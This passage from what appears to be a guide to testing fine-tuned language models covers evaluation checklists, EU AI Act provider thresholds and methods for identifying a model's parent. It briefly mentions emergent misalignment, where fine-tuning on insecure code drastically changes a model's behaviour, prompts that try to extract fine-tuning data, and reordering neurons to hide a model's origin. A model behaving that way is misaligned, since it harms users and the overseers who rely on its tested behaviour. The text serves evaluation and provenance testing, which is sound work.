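- **The new task**, with the chat template and sampling settings that users will have, and with both strict and lenient marking.
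- **Earlier skills**, especially following instructions, programming, mathematics and any languages that users need.
- **Refusals**, using harmful requests and also harmless ones that resemble them.
- **Conduct on unrelated open questions**, with several samples per question, to catch effects such as emergent misalignment.
- **Facts the parent knew**, along with questions that have no answer.
- **Confidence**, including any threshold below which a person checks the answer.
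- **Consistency** over repeated attempts and rewordings.
- **Privacy**, using prompts that try to extract records from the fine-tuning data.
- **The verifiers**, measured by the share of the new model's own errors that they catch.

The last item is easy to forget because the reviewers and test suites haven't changed, but a catch rate depends on the model as well as the reviewer. In Wen and colleagues' study, the share of errors that programming reviewers caught fell from 70% to 52% when only the model changed.

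The best check is to give the parent and the tuned model the same questions and compare their answers one by one. Suppose that on a 500-question test, the tuned model misses 30 questions that the parent got right and correctly answers 20 that the parent missed. The score falls by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance, but a tester who reads the 30 new wrong answers may find that most involve dates or negative numbers. If the models sample their answers, running the parent twice shows how many answers change without any fine-tuning.

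Finding rare faults requires larger tests. If a fault appears in 1% of answers, a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. If 300 prompts produce no failure, the true rate on similar prompts is probably below 1%. A small update requires the same tests because it can still have a large effect.

### European rules on modified models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model could count as the provider of a new model, and the European Commission's guidelines set a threshold for this.

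According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the changes and the new training data. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

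The threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. Fine-tuning by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life cycle, however much compute it uses, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The underlying criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which regulators assess case by case, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge.

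The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. A common rough estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, one five-hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Judging by GPU-hours, even the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 used well under a third of the pretraining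 compute.

A compute threshold is easy to measure against and spares small companies paperwork, but compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of insecure code can change behaviour drastically while using a negligible fraction of the threshold. The original provider's documentation describes the parent model, so a downstream company has to retest the model itself to learn what its fine-tuning changed.

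### Identifying a model's parent

These comparisons require knowing which model is the parent, and developers don't always disclose it. A tester can often identify the parent anyway, because fine-tuning leaves a model much closer to its parent than to any unrelated model.

With access to both sets of weights, the tester can compare matching matrices using the cosine similarity,

cos(W, W′) = Σ wᵢwᵢ′ / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖)

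The cosine similarity of two matrices is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, so the similarity of two independent random matrices this large is typically about 0.0002 above or below zero. If fine-tuning adds a change one hundredth as long as the original matrix and at right angles to it, the similarity is still 0.99995. Independent training runs almost never produce such a match by chance. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its neurons, which makes this comparison unreliable without changing the model's outputs. The tester may therefore have to match up the neurons first.

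A tester who can only send prompts to a model has to judge its origin from its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that sends many random prompts to the suspect model, the supposed parent and several unrelated models. Agreement with the parent proves little by itself, because any two good models will continue many texts in the same way. The test therefore checks whether the suspect agrees with the supposed parent more often than with any of the unrelated models.

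Suppose the suspect model gives the same next token as the supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and as the closest unrelated model on 480. The gap of 14 percentage points is more than six times its standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With unrelated models for comparison, the tester also doesn't have to guess how much agreement to expect after fine-tuning. Heavier fine-tuning narrows the gap, but using more prompts can partly make up for that.

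A positive result doesn't always identify the direct parent. Two models fine-tuned from the same base will resemble each other, so the tester should include the base and its other known descendants among the candidates. Distillation can also make one model's outputs resemble another's even if they share no weights. If the weights are available, comparing them can show whether one model's weights were copied from the other or it was only trained to imitate the other's answers.
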